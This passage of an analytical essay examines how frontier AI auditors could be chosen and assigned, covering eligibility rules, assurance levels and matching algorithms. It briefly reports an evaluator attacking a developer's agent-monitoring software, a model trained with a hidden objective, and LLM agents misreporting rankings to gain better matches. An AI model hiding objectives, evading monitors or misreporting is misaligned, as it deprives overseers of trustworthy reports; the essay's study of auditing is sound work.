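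Clear, published criteria and written reasons would let a rejected auditor show that officials had treated it differently from others, though accreditation would still involve judgement. The US cybersecurity agency CISA never published clear membership criteria for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership with industry that it set up in 2021. The first members were mostly large cloud and security vendors, and CISA's own advisory committee later told it to make the requirements more transparent, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

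The authority also has to know its subject. In June 2026, a former White House staffer wrote in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know how a developer could get a powerful model approved for release. Within days of the hiring of a new head for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian body for testing AI, senior officials had dismissed that person. Many of the center's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order. A body in that condition could hardly judge which auditors belonged on a list, even if it could maintain one.

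Enforcement is even harder to decentralise. A protocol can assign an auditor to a system, but the developer controls the computers it runs on and can refuse access. A deposit makes refusal expensive, but a company with billions in revenue might forfeit it to avoid a damaging report. Thurnherr and colleagues mention that public bodies could require companies to share model access with particular evaluators, which takes legal power. Private auditors have little power to apply such pressure. Scholl criticises Fathom's plan for independent verification because the only meaningful penalty auditors could impose on a developer would cut off their own income.

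Even an authority with legal powers may not use them. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of only $745,000. He adds that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because that would leave even fewer of them. An AI regulator would have the same problem if the auditor it wanted to bar were the only one qualified to test for biological weapons risks. Funding new auditors, as the Federation of American Scientists proposes, would therefore also make enforcement more credible.

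### The case for a central body

One argument for a central body is that it can be held accountable. If an assigned auditor misses a danger, Congress can question the head of an agency and a court can review the agency's decision. When several organisations jointly run a protocol, each can blame the others or the algorithm. A developer also needs somewhere to appeal if it believes its assigned auditor will leak its secrets, and an auditor needs the same if a developer obstructs its work.

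Hard cases are another reason someone has to use judgment. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the evaluators' standard AEF-1 with an invented example. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation group with money from his father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. California's AB 1405 would apply to the job talks, and a legislator could write rules against the other ties, but people with enough at stake will find arrangements that no rule anticipated. AB 1405 therefore also bars any interest likely to impair objectivity, and a person has to decide which interests those are.

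The same is true of the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose signatories want evaluators to have no other "significant commercial business" with the developers they examine. Deciding whether Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools is significant takes judgement.

Public control also has some precedent where the stakes are high. Thurnherr and colleagues cite a study by Stein and others of nine auditing regimes, which found that government bodies, or private firms they appoint, tended to be more involved in audits of high-risk areas with sensitive information. Many AI evaluations fit that description. However, the study compared existing practice and did not show that the public regimes caught more problems. It also found that too much public involvement might make a regime less efficient.

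Most of these arguments support an authority that writes rules, hears appeals and punishes breaches, but they give little reason for it to choose each auditor as well. An agency can answer to Congress for its eligibility criteria while a public lottery picks among the auditors that meet them. The agency can also hear objections to an auditor and publish its reasons for each decision before the draw, when nobody yet knows whom the decision will help.

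Emergencies are harder to fit into this arrangement. After an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, investigators may need to start within days, and an official can call the best-qualified team faster than participants can submit preferences. A list of eligible auditors drawn up in advance would save some time, but the first team on it might be busy or might have tested the system that failed.

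The small number of participants is another reason to use a central body. With a handful of frontier developers and a few dozen auditors, an honest official could work out the assignments by hand in an afternoon. Cryptography is worth using only if developers and auditors doubt the honesty of the official or a successor.

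## Which auditors are eligible for which system

An official or protocol that assigns auditors to systems needs a list of eligible pairs. Most of the eligibility rules concern the pair, so a competent, honest and available auditor can still be ineligible for a particular system. The table lists the rules.

| Rule | What someone has to check | Evidence | Absolute or a matter of degree |
|---|---|---|---|
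| Competence | Whether the auditor can test for the risk in question | Qualifications, past audits, proficiency tests | Degree, usually with a minimum |
| Access | Whether the auditor can use and protect the access the audit needs | Security arrangements, technical staff | Degree |
| Clearance and jurisdiction | Whether named people may lawfully see the material | Clearances, nationality, export rules | Absolute |
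| Equity | Shares in the developer that auditors or their families own | Signed declarations, public registers | Absolute for the lead auditor |
| Revenue dependence | The developer's share of the auditor's income | Accounts | Degree, which a rule turns into a limit |
| Cooling-off | Time since the auditor's staff worked for the developer | Employment records | Absolute, with exceptions |
| Rotation | How long the auditor has served this developer | The register of past assignments | Absolute |
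| Capacity | Free staff with the right skills | Staffing plans | Absolute at any one time |
| Release date | Whether the audit fits in before release | Both sides' calendars | Absolute once the developer has set the date |

### Competence

A general licence is little guide to whether an auditor suits a given system. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that official approval should be limited to defined categories of work. Approval to examine AI tutors in classrooms, for example, would not extend to examining cyber capabilities. The register would then need a separate entry for each auditor in each risk area.

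Skills also differ by type of work. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Buck of Redwood Research distinguishes generating facts (such as by testing a model for dangerous capabilities) from analysing evidence (such as by reviewing a developer's own risk report). Buck suggests that the two plausibly need very different skills, and sees little benefit in having one organisation both test a company's security and write the overall assessment. If that is right, a group that is excellent at testing may be a mediocre choice to lead an audit.

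There is little public evidence on which to judge auditors. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 reports from 2023 to early 2025 in which developers or outsiders evaluated frontier systems. Twelve gave details of the evaluators' expertise and only three described their background. On a scale from 0 to 2, the reports averaged 0.15 for explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid. An official who tried to fill in a register of auditors from published reports would have had to leave most of it blank. The scores measure what the reports disclosed, not the quality of the testing, and disclosure may have improved since.

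Kalkar and colleagues suggest borrowing proficiency tests from forensic laboratories. An independent body would give evaluators practical tasks and measure how well they do. It could disguise some of the tests as routine work, to see whether evaluators are as careful when they don't know they're being tested. No institution yet accredits or certifies AI evaluators, so for now Kalkar and colleagues would have officials check only technical skill, knowledge of the field and documented quality control. Officials would later inspect a sample of each auditor's work and stop giving new assignments to auditors with serious or repeated failures.

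For some risks, such as deception, even the most skilled evaluators may be unable to show that the available tests support a firm conclusion. A strict competence rule would then leave a system with no eligible auditor. Kalkar and colleagues would instead have auditors disclose that no validated method exists. That seems better than having no audit, as long as readers don't take the result to mean that the system is safe.

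### Access and the AI Assurance Levels

How competent and independent an auditor must be depends on how deep the audit goes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify. In the table, black-box access means sending the system inputs and reading its outputs, white-box access means seeing everything inside the model, and grey-box access lies in between.

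| Level | Access and duration | What the audit can detect | Who audits | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access to several versions, for weeks to a few months | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps in safeguards | One organisation or a small team | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews, for months | Negligence, selective reporting of results | Accredited auditors, with specialist subcontractors | $1 million or more |
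| AAL-3 | White-box access and authority to examine anything, for years | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Several accredited auditors, whom the developer does not pay | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checks of hardware, records and sites | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Lead auditors and subcontractors, probably with government involvement | Several million dollars a year |

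Brundage and colleagues describe their cost figures as loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

An auditor might qualify for a system at AAL-1 but fail the stricter independence rules at AAL-3, so the level must be set before anyone can list the eligible auditors. The developer should not set it, because it could choose a shallow audit to keep certain auditors away from its internal records.

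The assurance level also affects what counts as one assignment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because a well-controlled public product reveals little about an internal model with wider permissions. Each system can be assigned separately at AAL-1, but at higher levels one lead auditor would probably have to take all of a developer's systems, which would be matched as one large system.

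Recent audits do not fit neatly into one level. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first case in which an outside evaluator worked inside a developer's internal systems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the software Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The access was deeper than at AAL-1, but the length of the audit was typical of that level. After the Hugging Face attack, investigators spent only six days on site at OpenAI and could not query the main model involved.

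It is not obvious how much access an auditor needs. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied three things at once: how far into a model an auditor could see, how many queries it could make, and how large a neural network it could use to analyse the answers. They measured how well these simulated auditors did at three tasks:

- Estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently. Here queries and computing power mattered more than access.
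- Detecting whether a developer had swapped a model's real answer for its answer to a different input. Here access was decisive.
- Detecting lies by four large language models. Most of the benefit of access came from the first hidden layer (an internal stage of the model's processing) that the auditor could see.

For some tasks, a developer that refuses deep access could compensate by allowing more queries. The first two experiments used small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, and none of the three tested for dangerous capabilities. Goyal and colleagues also mention an earlier exercise in which researchers hid an objective inside a model. A team with the model's weights and training data found it, and a team with only outside access did not. The same exercise would make a good proficiency test for auditors.

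*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) draws on Raji and colleagues to argue that model access, legal protection and institutional legitimacy all affect who can carry out an audit that matters, and that these are unevenly distributed. An auditor's eligibility should not depend on the developer agreeing to give it access, because the developer could then veto any auditor by refusing. It makes more sense to fix the access in advance and grant it to whoever wins the assignment. The eligibility check then covers only whether the auditor can use that access and protect what it sees. Enclaves could make that protection easier, since the auditor would not need to hold the model.

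### Clearance, jurisdiction and rival developers

Legal limits on who may see sensitive material leave little discretion in deciding which auditors are eligible. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain information. An AAL-4 audit may also need people with security clearances from more than one country. These limits apply to individuals, so a firm with 40 evaluators, three of them cleared, can assign only those three to classified work.

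*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) would directly involve public bodies in the most sensitive model tests, especially those with grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors could do black-box tests and review a company's governance and security under public supervision. The list of eligible auditors for the sensitive tests might then contain only one government institute, so no matching would be needed. The paper roughly estimates that such a body could need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU.

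Developers also worry about their secrets reaching competitors through a shared auditor. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them and limiting what they can take off site. A stricter rule would forbid an auditor to work for two rivals at once, but there are so few specialists that the only good biology group could then serve just one developer. A compromise would be for the auditor to assign separate teams to rival developers, though the developers would have to trust those teams not to share information.

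### Shares, income and former employers

Many people who understand frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it, so Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer they audit. Other team members could keep theirs if they disclosed them. Kalkar and colleagues support a stricter rule, which they credit to Stosz and others (2025). It would exclude anyone who owns such shares or has an immediate family member who does. Neither rule would cover the METR investigator's tie to OpenAI through marriage unless the investigator or their spouse also owned shares.

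The limit on revenue from one client is harder to set. In other fields the benchmark is usually 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees, and Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher one. Even an auditor that earned all its income in equal shares from the six signatories of the White House accord would get 16.7% from each, making it ineligible to audit any of them under either benchmark. It could comply by finding other clients, but requiring this favours large consultancies with little experience of frontier AI over small groups that work on nothing else.

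According to Brundage and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, prohibits payment that depends on the result, and lets evaluators choose their methods. Disclosure helps readers of a report, but someone still has to decide how much dependence makes an evaluator ineligible.

Cooling-off periods keep people from auditing a company they have recently left, or joining one they have recently audited. Long periods would exclude many of the people with the most relevant experience, so Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a recent employee of the developer work on the audit as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task. They acknowledge that the lead auditor might then lead in name only while the subcontractor does the real work. Making lead auditors sign their findings would discourage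 this somewhat.

Social ties between auditors and AI companies cannot be measured the way shares or fees can. Kalkar and colleagues cite work by Bogen and others on evaluators and company staff who share friends, professional networks and ideas about AI risk, which could lead to a "monoculture". Banning such ties would probably leave no auditors eligible. Recruiting auditors from other fields would help more but take years.

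### Rotation

A rotation rule caps how many years an auditor may serve the same client. This limits how friendly the auditor and client can become, and a new auditor may notice problems that the last one had stopped looking for. Gujarat's auditors were lenient despite such a rule, so rotation cannot replace the other safeguards.

Rotation can require more auditors than there are. Suppose an auditor may serve a system for T years and must then stay away for B years. If everyone serves full terms, the system needs at least this many eligible auditors, rounded up:

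1 + B/T

If auditors must take a three-year break after each term, a system needs two auditors when terms last three years and four when they last one year. Many frontier systems may not have four eligible specialists.

The other drawback of rotating auditors is lost knowledge, which grows with the depth of the audit. A three-week test through an outside connection is easy to hand over to a new auditor. But at AAL-3 the lead auditor stays for several years, and Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work inside developers continuously, partly because people who already know the systems can investigate an incident faster. A short rotation period would defeat the purpose of this. One compromise is to rotate individual evaluators but keep the same organisation. That reduces personal ties, though the organisation still has an interest in keeping the client.

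### Capacity and release dates

An auditor's capacity is harder to express in free weeks of work by people with the right skills than in number of audits, but weeks are more accurate because audits differ enormously in size. METR's pilot at Anthropic took one person three weeks, while an AAL-3 audit would occupy a team for years. A firm with 30 free weeks could take three ten-week audits, but only one 25-week audit. Some weeks should also stay in reserve, because an incident can create urgent work, and Kalkar and colleagues want auditors to review their findings again whenever a developer deploys an updated model.

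An audit that needs 20 business days does not fit into a window as short as SecureBio's. But if the rule excluded every auditor that could not meet the developer's release date, a developer could get rid of the careful ones by announcing the date late, leaving only those willing to do the job in a week. A better rule fixes the length of the audit and delays the release until the audit is finished, or assigns the auditor months ahead. Audits at AAL-2 take months anyway and cannot depend on a single launch.

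### From the list to the best assignment

With the eligible pairs known, choosing among them becomes a standard mathematical problem. Let x_ij be 1 if auditor j gets system i, and 0 otherwise. Let w_ij be the fit of the pair, a score for how well the auditor suits the system, d_i the number of auditors that system i needs, and c_j the number of systems that auditor j can take. The task is to maximise the total fit,

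Σ_i Σ_j w_ij × x_ij

subject to three conditions:

- Σ_j x_ij = d_i for every system i, so that each system gets the auditors it needs.
- Σ_i x_ij ≤ c_j for every auditor j, so that nobody gets too much work.
- x_ij = 0 for every ineligible pair.

A small example has three systems and four auditors, P, Q, R and S. Each system needs one auditor, and each auditor can take at most one system. The numbers are fit scores, and a dash marks an ineligible pair.

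| | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 9 | 6 | 5 | – |
| System 2 | 8 | 7 | – | – |
| System 3 | – | 8 | 6 | 3 |

The obvious method, repeatedly taking the best available pair, can leave a system with no auditor. Here, system 1 gets P, with a fit of 9. P is now busy, so the best remaining pair is system 3 with Q, at 8. Only R and S are left, and neither is eligible for system 2.

Seven assignments cover all three systems. The best one gives P to system 1, Q to system 2 and R to system 3, for a total of 9 + 7 + 6 = 22. System 3 gets its second choice so that system 2 can have an auditor. Well-known algorithms find the best assignment quickly even for thousands of systems, as long as each audit counts as one unit of capacity.

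The second-best assignment gives R to system 1, P to system 2 and Q to system 3, for a total of 21. If someone raised Q's score for system 3 from 8 to 10, that total would rise to 23, above the current best of 22, and all three systems would change auditors. So whoever sets the scores has almost as much influence as a broker who picks the auditors directly. Scores would be harder to manipulate if they came from published criteria, fixed before anyone knows which systems are due for an audit.

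Maximising total fit is also disputable. It gives a point of fit the same weight for every system, although a mistake about one system could do far more harm than a mistake about another. If fit counted double for system 3 because it was the most dangerous, the second-best assignment would win by 29 to 28.

The scores can handle rules that are a matter of degree. A mild conflict of interest could lower a pair's score by two points instead of making the pair ineligible, which keeps more auditors available. But if serious conflicts were also scored this way, an auditor's great skill could outweigh them. Direct shareholdings and legal bars are better kept as absolute rules, with deductions used only for weaker concerns such as an old professional tie.

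### How one strict rule can leave a system without an auditor

Suppose the authority requires a minimum fit of 6. This rules out pairing system 1 with R and system 3 with S, but the best assignment is still available. If the authority raises the minimum to 7, the only remaining pairs are system 1 with P, system 2 with P or Q, and system 3 with Q. Every system still has an eligible auditor, but no assignment covers all three systems because only two auditors, P and Q, remain eligible.

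The mathematician Philip Hall proved a general test for this in 1935. If each system needs one auditor and each auditor can take one system, a full matching exists exactly when every group of systems has at least as many eligible auditors as systems. An auditor counts as eligible for a group if it is eligible for at least one system in it. In the example, each system and each pair of systems passes, but the three together fail, so checking systems one at a time is not enough. If auditors can take several systems, the test uses their total capacity instead of their number.

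A group that fails the check identifies the shortage, and an authority could publish it as the reason for an exception. There are several ways out in the example:

- The authority could accept R for system 3 with a fit of 6, which restores the total of 22.
- Q could hire a second team and take both system 2 and system 3, for a total of 24.
- The developer of system 2 could wait until P has finished with system 1. Every system then gets its best auditor, and the total is 25.

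Waiting gives the best audits and costs the developer of system 2 the most, so it will probably lobby for one of the others.

Rotation can create the same kind of shortage a few years after it is adopted. Suppose no auditor may examine the same system two years running. The example then alternates between the two best assignments, with totals of 22 and 21, so rotation lowers the total by only 1 every second year. If auditors must instead wait two years before returning to a system, system 2 has no eligible auditor in the third year, because P and Q have both audited it by then. Officials should therefore check eligibility for several future years before they adopt a rotation rule.

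### Audits that need teams

A frontier audit can require experts in biology, cyberattacks, security and corporate governance, and few organisations have them all. Brundage and colleagues propose that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit and bring in subcontractors. Kalkar and colleagues would allow consortia, provided that a lead auditor takes the same responsibility.

If the parts of an audit are independent, the matching can treat each part as a separate system. Suppose system 1 needs a cyber specialist and a biology specialist, and only P qualifies for the cyber task and only Q for the biology task. There are now four places to fill and four auditors, but system 2 gets no auditor because only P and Q are eligible for it. Hall's check still detects the shortage, because the two tasks and system 2 form a group of three with only two eligible auditors.

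Independence rules between team members are harder to handle. At AAL-4, for example, several teams would verify the same facts with no shared dependencies. Suppose system 1 needs any two of its eligible auditors. The best assignment puts P and R on system 1, Q on system 2 and S on system 3, for a total of 24. If P and R have the same owner, both are still eligible, but they can't work on system 1 together. P and Q must then swap places, and the total falls to 22. A list of eligible auditor-system pairs can't express this rule, and Hall's check no longer guarantees a solution. For large problems with such rules, no known method is fast in every case.

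With a few dozen auditors, the computing should still be manageable. Scoring the teams is the bigger obstacle. A team's quality is not the sum of its members' scores, because two excellent biologists do not make up for a missing security expert. Each team would therefore need its own score, and 36 auditors can form 7,140 different teams of three, which is too many to score for each system.

The authority could instead assign only the lead auditor and let it recruit the rest from the eligible list. This is much simpler and resembles how auditors already use subcontractors. But it brings back the problem of taking the best pair first, since the first lead auditor to recruit may hire the only specialist that another system needs. Reserving the scarcest specialists before the lead auditors start recruiting would prevent the worst cases.

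## Matching by the preferences of developers and auditors

Whoever sets the fit scores in the last section has a lot of power over the result. An alternative is to ask developers and auditors to rank each other by whom they would like to work with, and compute the assignment from those rankings. Medical graduates in the United States have found their first hospital jobs this way since 1952. Rankings can reflect information that no official has, such as that an auditor's best biologist is about to leave. They can also reflect a developer's wish for an easy audit, which is the main reason to doubt that the method suits auditing.

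### Blocking pairs and deferred acceptance

Suppose an authority has assigned all the auditors, and a developer and an auditor then discover that they would both rather have each other than the partners they got. They have a reason to abandon the assignment and make their own deal. Economists call them a blocking pair. Write μ(i) for the auditor that the matching μ gives to system i, and μ(j) for the system it gives to auditor j. The pair (i, j) blocks μ if

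j ≻_i μ(i) and i ≻_j μ(j)

where a ≻_i b means that i prefers a to b. A matching is stable if no pair blocks it and nobody has a partner they would rather do without. The last condition needs adjusting for audits, because some developers would prefer to have no auditor at all. A law that makes audits compulsory would also have to make developers rank every eligible auditor.

The three systems from the last section now belong to three different developers. The table lists everyone's ranking, best first.

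| Developer of | Ranks the auditors | Auditor | Ranks the systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | Q, P, R | P | 2, 1 |
| System 2 | Q, P | Q | 3, 2, 1 |
| System 3 | R, Q, S | R | 1, 3 |
| | | S | 3 |

Giving Q to system 1, P to system 2 and R to system 3 would cover every system. This matching would be unstable, though, because developer 2 prefers Q to P, and Q prefers system 2 to system 1.

In 1962 the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proved that a stable matching always exists in markets like this one, and gave a procedure for finding it. The economist Roth (2007), in *Deferred Acceptance Algorithms*, sets out the steps, which look like this when developers propose:

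1. Each developer proposes to its first choice.
2. Each auditor provisionally keeps the best proposal it has received and rejects the others.
3. Each rejected developer proposes to the next auditor on its list, and the auditors again keep only the best proposal so far.
4. When no rejected developer has anyone left to ask, the provisional acceptances become final.

The example takes two rounds.

| Round | Proposals | Responses |
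|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to Q, 2 to Q, 3 to R | Q keeps 2 and rejects 1; R keeps 3 |
| 2 | 1 to P | P keeps 1 |

System 1 gets P, system 2 gets Q and system 3 gets R. Developer 1 still prefers Q to P, but it has already asked Q, which turned it down for a system Q preferred. The same reasoning applies whenever a developer prefers another auditor to its own, so no blocking pair remains.

If the auditors propose instead, P proposes to audit system 2, Q and S propose to audit system 3, and R proposes to audit system 1. Developer 3 prefers Q, so it rejects S, which has no other developer to propose to. R is matched with system 1, P with system 2 and Q with system 3. This matching and the one reached when developers propose are the only stable matchings in the example. P, Q and R all get their first choice when auditors propose and their second when developers do. Gale and Shapley showed that the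 proposing side always gets the best partners that any stable matching allows. The other side gets the worst, so deciding who proposes is a policy choice.

Developers could carry out these steps without a broker by contacting auditors themselves. American employers of clinical psychologists once did roughly this by telephone. On "selection day", offers opened at 9 am, each candidate could hold only one at a time, and the process ended at 4 pm. According to Roth, the deadline came before employers had made all their offers, participants began to act strategically, and the market moved to a central clearinghouse in 1999. A market with only a few developers could more easily finish in time. But each auditor would learn which developers wanted to work with it and when each one approached it, which is one reason to consider encrypted versions.

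### Why stability cannot cure a shortage

S gets no system in either matching. By the rural hospitals theorem, when nobody is indifferent between two partners, every stable matching leaves out the same participants. The name comes from rural hospitals that could not fill their posts, and from the hope that a different algorithm might help them. If an auditor can take several systems, it fills the same number of places in every stable matching. An authority therefore cannot find an auditor for an unmatched system by letting the other side propose or by switching to another stable procedure.

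Requiring stability can even leave a system without an auditor. Suppose developers and auditors all rank by the fit scores from the last section. System 1 and auditor P are then each other's first choice, and so are system 3 and auditor Q. Every stable matching must include both pairs, since either pair would otherwise block it. This leaves system 2 without an auditor, the same result as repeatedly taking the best available pair.

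*The Attention Cost of Stable Matching* (Aguiar and Hong, 2026) calculates how large this effect is in big random markets with equal numbers on both sides. To match 99% of participants, a stable procedure needs an average of about 21 mutually acceptable options per participant. Without the stability requirement, about five are enough. With an average of only two options, the paper's formulas imply that a stable matching leaves about 31% of participants unmatched, compared with 22% for the largest possible matching. The paper also replays records from speed-dating events, where stable matching covered 85.9% of the smaller side and the largest possible matching covered 95.3%. The AI auditing market is much smaller and far from random, so these percentages do not apply to it, but there too a stable matching can never cover more systems than the largest possible matching.

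### Who can gain by misreporting

Developers have no reason to lie about their rankings if they make the proposals and each needs one auditor. Auditors do not commit until the end, so if a developer's favourite refuses it, that does not hurt its chances with the next auditor on its list.

The auditors can gain by lying in this version. Suppose Q pretends that system 3 is the only one it would accept. It rejects systems 1 and 2 in the first round. Their developers both turn to P, which keeps system 2. Developer 1 then asks R, which prefers system 1 and drops system 3. Developer 3 asks Q, which gets its first choice. The result is now the one the auditors would have got by proposing.

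This is risky because Q has to guess the others' rankings. If R had preferred system 3 to system 1, the lie would have left Q without work and system 1 without an auditor. An authority could reduce the risk by requiring auditors to rank every system they are eligible to audit. No auditor in the example can gain by reordering a complete list, although reordering sometimes works in other markets.

Roth (1982) proved in *The Economics of Matching* that every stable procedure gives someone a reason to lie in some cases. The example shows why, because it has two stable matchings and a stable procedure must choose one. If it chooses the developers' favourite, Q can make the auditors' favourite the only stable matching by listing only system 3. If it chooses the auditors' favourite, developer 1 can make the developers' favourite the only stable matching by dropping R from its list. The authority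 can remove this incentive for one side, but removing it for both would mean giving up stability.

Developers could still collude even if each one does best by reporting its preferences honestly. Roth gives an example in which a participant is certain to end up with its last choice, but its earlier, unsuccessful proposals cause others to lose matches they prefer. It could skip those proposals without getting a worse match, and the others could pay it to do so. A handful of frontier developers could arrange this more easily than thousands of medical graduates.

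### Auditors with several teams and systems that need several auditors

An auditor with several teams can have a reason to lie about its preferences even when auditors make the proposals. Suppose auditor K has two teams, auditor L has one, and systems X, Y and Z each need one auditor. K ranks the systems X, Y, Z, and L ranks them Y, X, Z. The developer of X prefers L. The developers of Y and Z prefer K, though the developer of Z would accept L.

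If K is honest, it proposes to X and Y. L proposes to Y, which rejects L in favor of K, and then to X, which takes L and drops K. K ends up with Y and Z. But if K moves Z above Y on its list, it proposes to X and Z first. L then gets Y and never proposes to X, so K keeps X and Z, which it prefers to Y and Z.

K could also claim to have only one team. It would then get X alone, and nobody would audit Z. K gains from this if it values X more than Y and Z together. According to Roth, no stable procedure guarantees that participants with several places always do best by reporting their true capacity. An authority would have to check staffing plans to verify an auditor's claim that it is full.

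Systems that need a team create a more serious difficulty. Take only systems 1 and 2 and auditors P and Q, with one team each. System 1 needs both auditors, one for cyberattacks and one for biology, and has no use for either alone. System 2 needs one auditor and prefers Q. P would rather examine system 2, and Q would rather examine system 1. Each possible arrangement then gives someone a reason to break it:

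- If system 1 has both auditors, P leaves for system 2.
- If system 2 has P, Q is idle, and developer 2 replaces P with Q.
- If system 2 has Q, P is idle, and developer 1 can attract both of them.

The third change leads back to the first arrangement, so there is no stable matching. Deferred acceptance depends on participants never wanting to withdraw an accepted offer because another offer was refused. This condition holds when auditors can substitute for one another, but fails when one auditor is useful only together with another.

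The American medical match had a similar problem with married couples, who wanted two jobs near each other. According to lecture slides from ABFER, an Asian economics research network, about 95% of graduates took part in the match in its early decades. Participation fell in the 1970s and 1980s, especially among couples, who returned after the organisers changed the algorithm to accommodate them. So preference matching can still work with teams, though a stable result is no longer guaranteed. Matching only the lead auditors, as suggested in the last section, would avoid this problem.

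### What happens when AI agents negotiate

Developers and auditors could also skip the procedure and negotiate directly, perhaps through AI agents. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared the two approaches in simulated job, school and nursery markets. Each market had five participants on each side, played by GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, and everyone knew everyone else's preferences. The researchers ran 100 trials of every procedure in each of 30 settings.

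In one form of negotiation, the experimenters paired agents at random each round. In the other, the proposing agents chose whom to talk to. The agents could exchange messages and make formal offers for up to 30 rounds. Under deferred acceptance, each proposing agent submitted one ranking and a program computed the result.

| Procedure | Share of trials with a stable result |
|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | At least 86% in every setting |
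| Negotiation with partners chosen by the agents | Mostly below 70%, but 99–100% in three settings |
| Negotiation with random partners | At most 60% in any setting |

Deferred acceptance always gives a stable result for the rankings it receives, so when it failed, agents must have misreported their rankings. Hoshino and colleagues compared the agents with people from an earlier experiment on two sets of preferences. The agents reported truthfully 95% of the time on average, while people did so only about 55% of the time, even though truthful reporting was the best strategy for both. But under a rival procedure that makes every acceptance final at once, many agents misreported their rankings and often got better partners by doing so.

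The results suggest that bargaining is an unreliable way to reach a stable matching, even with complete information and only ten participants. But they don't show whether auditors would be honest when developers propose, because only the proposing side submitted rankings in the experiment, and theory predicts lying by the other side. The simulated markets also had no equivalent of a lenient auditor, so a stable result was always counted as a good one.

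Negotiation may improve with practice. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) describes a simulated Chinese marriage market in which language-model agents met only some of the possible partners and learned from experience who was likely to accept them. Their matches balanced welfare and stability well compared with those produced by the standard procedures. Developers and auditors would have fewer chances to learn, because there are few of them and each audit takes weeks or months.

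Ordinary software, rather than a language model, should compute the matching, whoever enters the rankings. Hosseini, Khanna and Singh (2025), in *Matching Markets Meet LLMs*, asked seven language models to find stable matchings themselves. With 50 participants on each side and random preferences, only one model succeeded at all, in 8% of cases. Newer models may well do better, but a short program finds a stable matching every time, and anyone can check its code.

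### The leniency objection

Doctors and hospitals both want the job to work out, and they bear most of the consequences if it doesn't. The main beneficiary of an AI audit is the public, and the public submits no ranking. This leads to the most serious objection to matching by preferences:

1. Developers tend to rank lenient auditors above strict ones.
2. Lenient auditors want to work for the developers that favour them.
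3. A stable matching cannot separate a developer and an auditor who both prefer each other to the partners they get.
4. Audits by such pairs are the least trustworthy.
5. A stable procedure therefore protects pairs that an audit scheme should break up.

The claim about developers is well supported by evidence from other industries, but there is little direct evidence from AI. In the example, each developer's first choice has a lower fit score than its second. This looks suspicious, but an official could not tell the reason for the preference. Q might be lenient or easier to work with, or developers might know something about it that the scores don't capture. A developer that fears missing a real danger could also want a strict auditor, as a few plants in Gujarat apparently did.

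The same auditor can be lenient or strict depending on its incentives, as in Gujarat. Using developers' rankings would bring back part of the old incentive to be lenient, since an auditor that writes a harsh report may drop down the lists the following year. The incentive would be weaker than when developers choose freely, because developers don't always get their first choice. Developer 1, for instance, ranks Q first but gets P. Even so, pleasing developers would improve an auditor's chances, so auditors that were strict at first might not stay strict.

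A matching's stability depends only on eligible pairs, so eligibility rules can exclude the worst conflicts of interest before the matching starts, though they can't exclude leniency that nobody has detected. If a developer and a lenient auditor rank each other first, every stable matching pairs them, whichever side proposes.

Some matching schemes may not need stability. Roth pointed out in 1982 that some institutions force participants to accept unstable assignments. In American professional sports drafts, for example, a player may negotiate only with the team that drafted him. Roth considered stability desirable where there is no compulsion. This applies to a voluntary audit scheme, because a developer and an auditor who dislike their assigned partners can leave and sign their own contract.

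Before the medical match, hospitals had no clearinghouse and competed so hard for students that by 1945 they were hiring them almost two years before graduation. When medical schools stopped this by withholding information about students, hospitals began making offers that candidates had to answer immediately. Without a clearinghouse, developers could similarly book the few good biology auditors years ahead, or give them only a day to answer an offer.

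But a law that recognizes only the assigned audit prevents this more directly, since an audit arranged by a blocking pair would not count. Stability would add too little to justify the risk of leniency, so the objection seems decisive against using developers' rankings in a compulsory scheme. The objection is weaker in a voluntary scheme, where developers would probably otherwise choose their own auditors. A stable matching at least takes account of the auditors' preferences and of competition between developers.

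### Ways to limit the developers' influence

The authority could keep some of the benefits of preferences by counting only the auditors'. Letting auditors propose is not enough, because developers still use their own rankings to decide which proposals to keep. The authority could instead ignore those rankings and let the auditors pick systems in a random order. No auditor with a single team could then gain by picking anything but its real favourite. However, S would pick before Q in half of all possible orders and take system 3, for which its fit is only 3.

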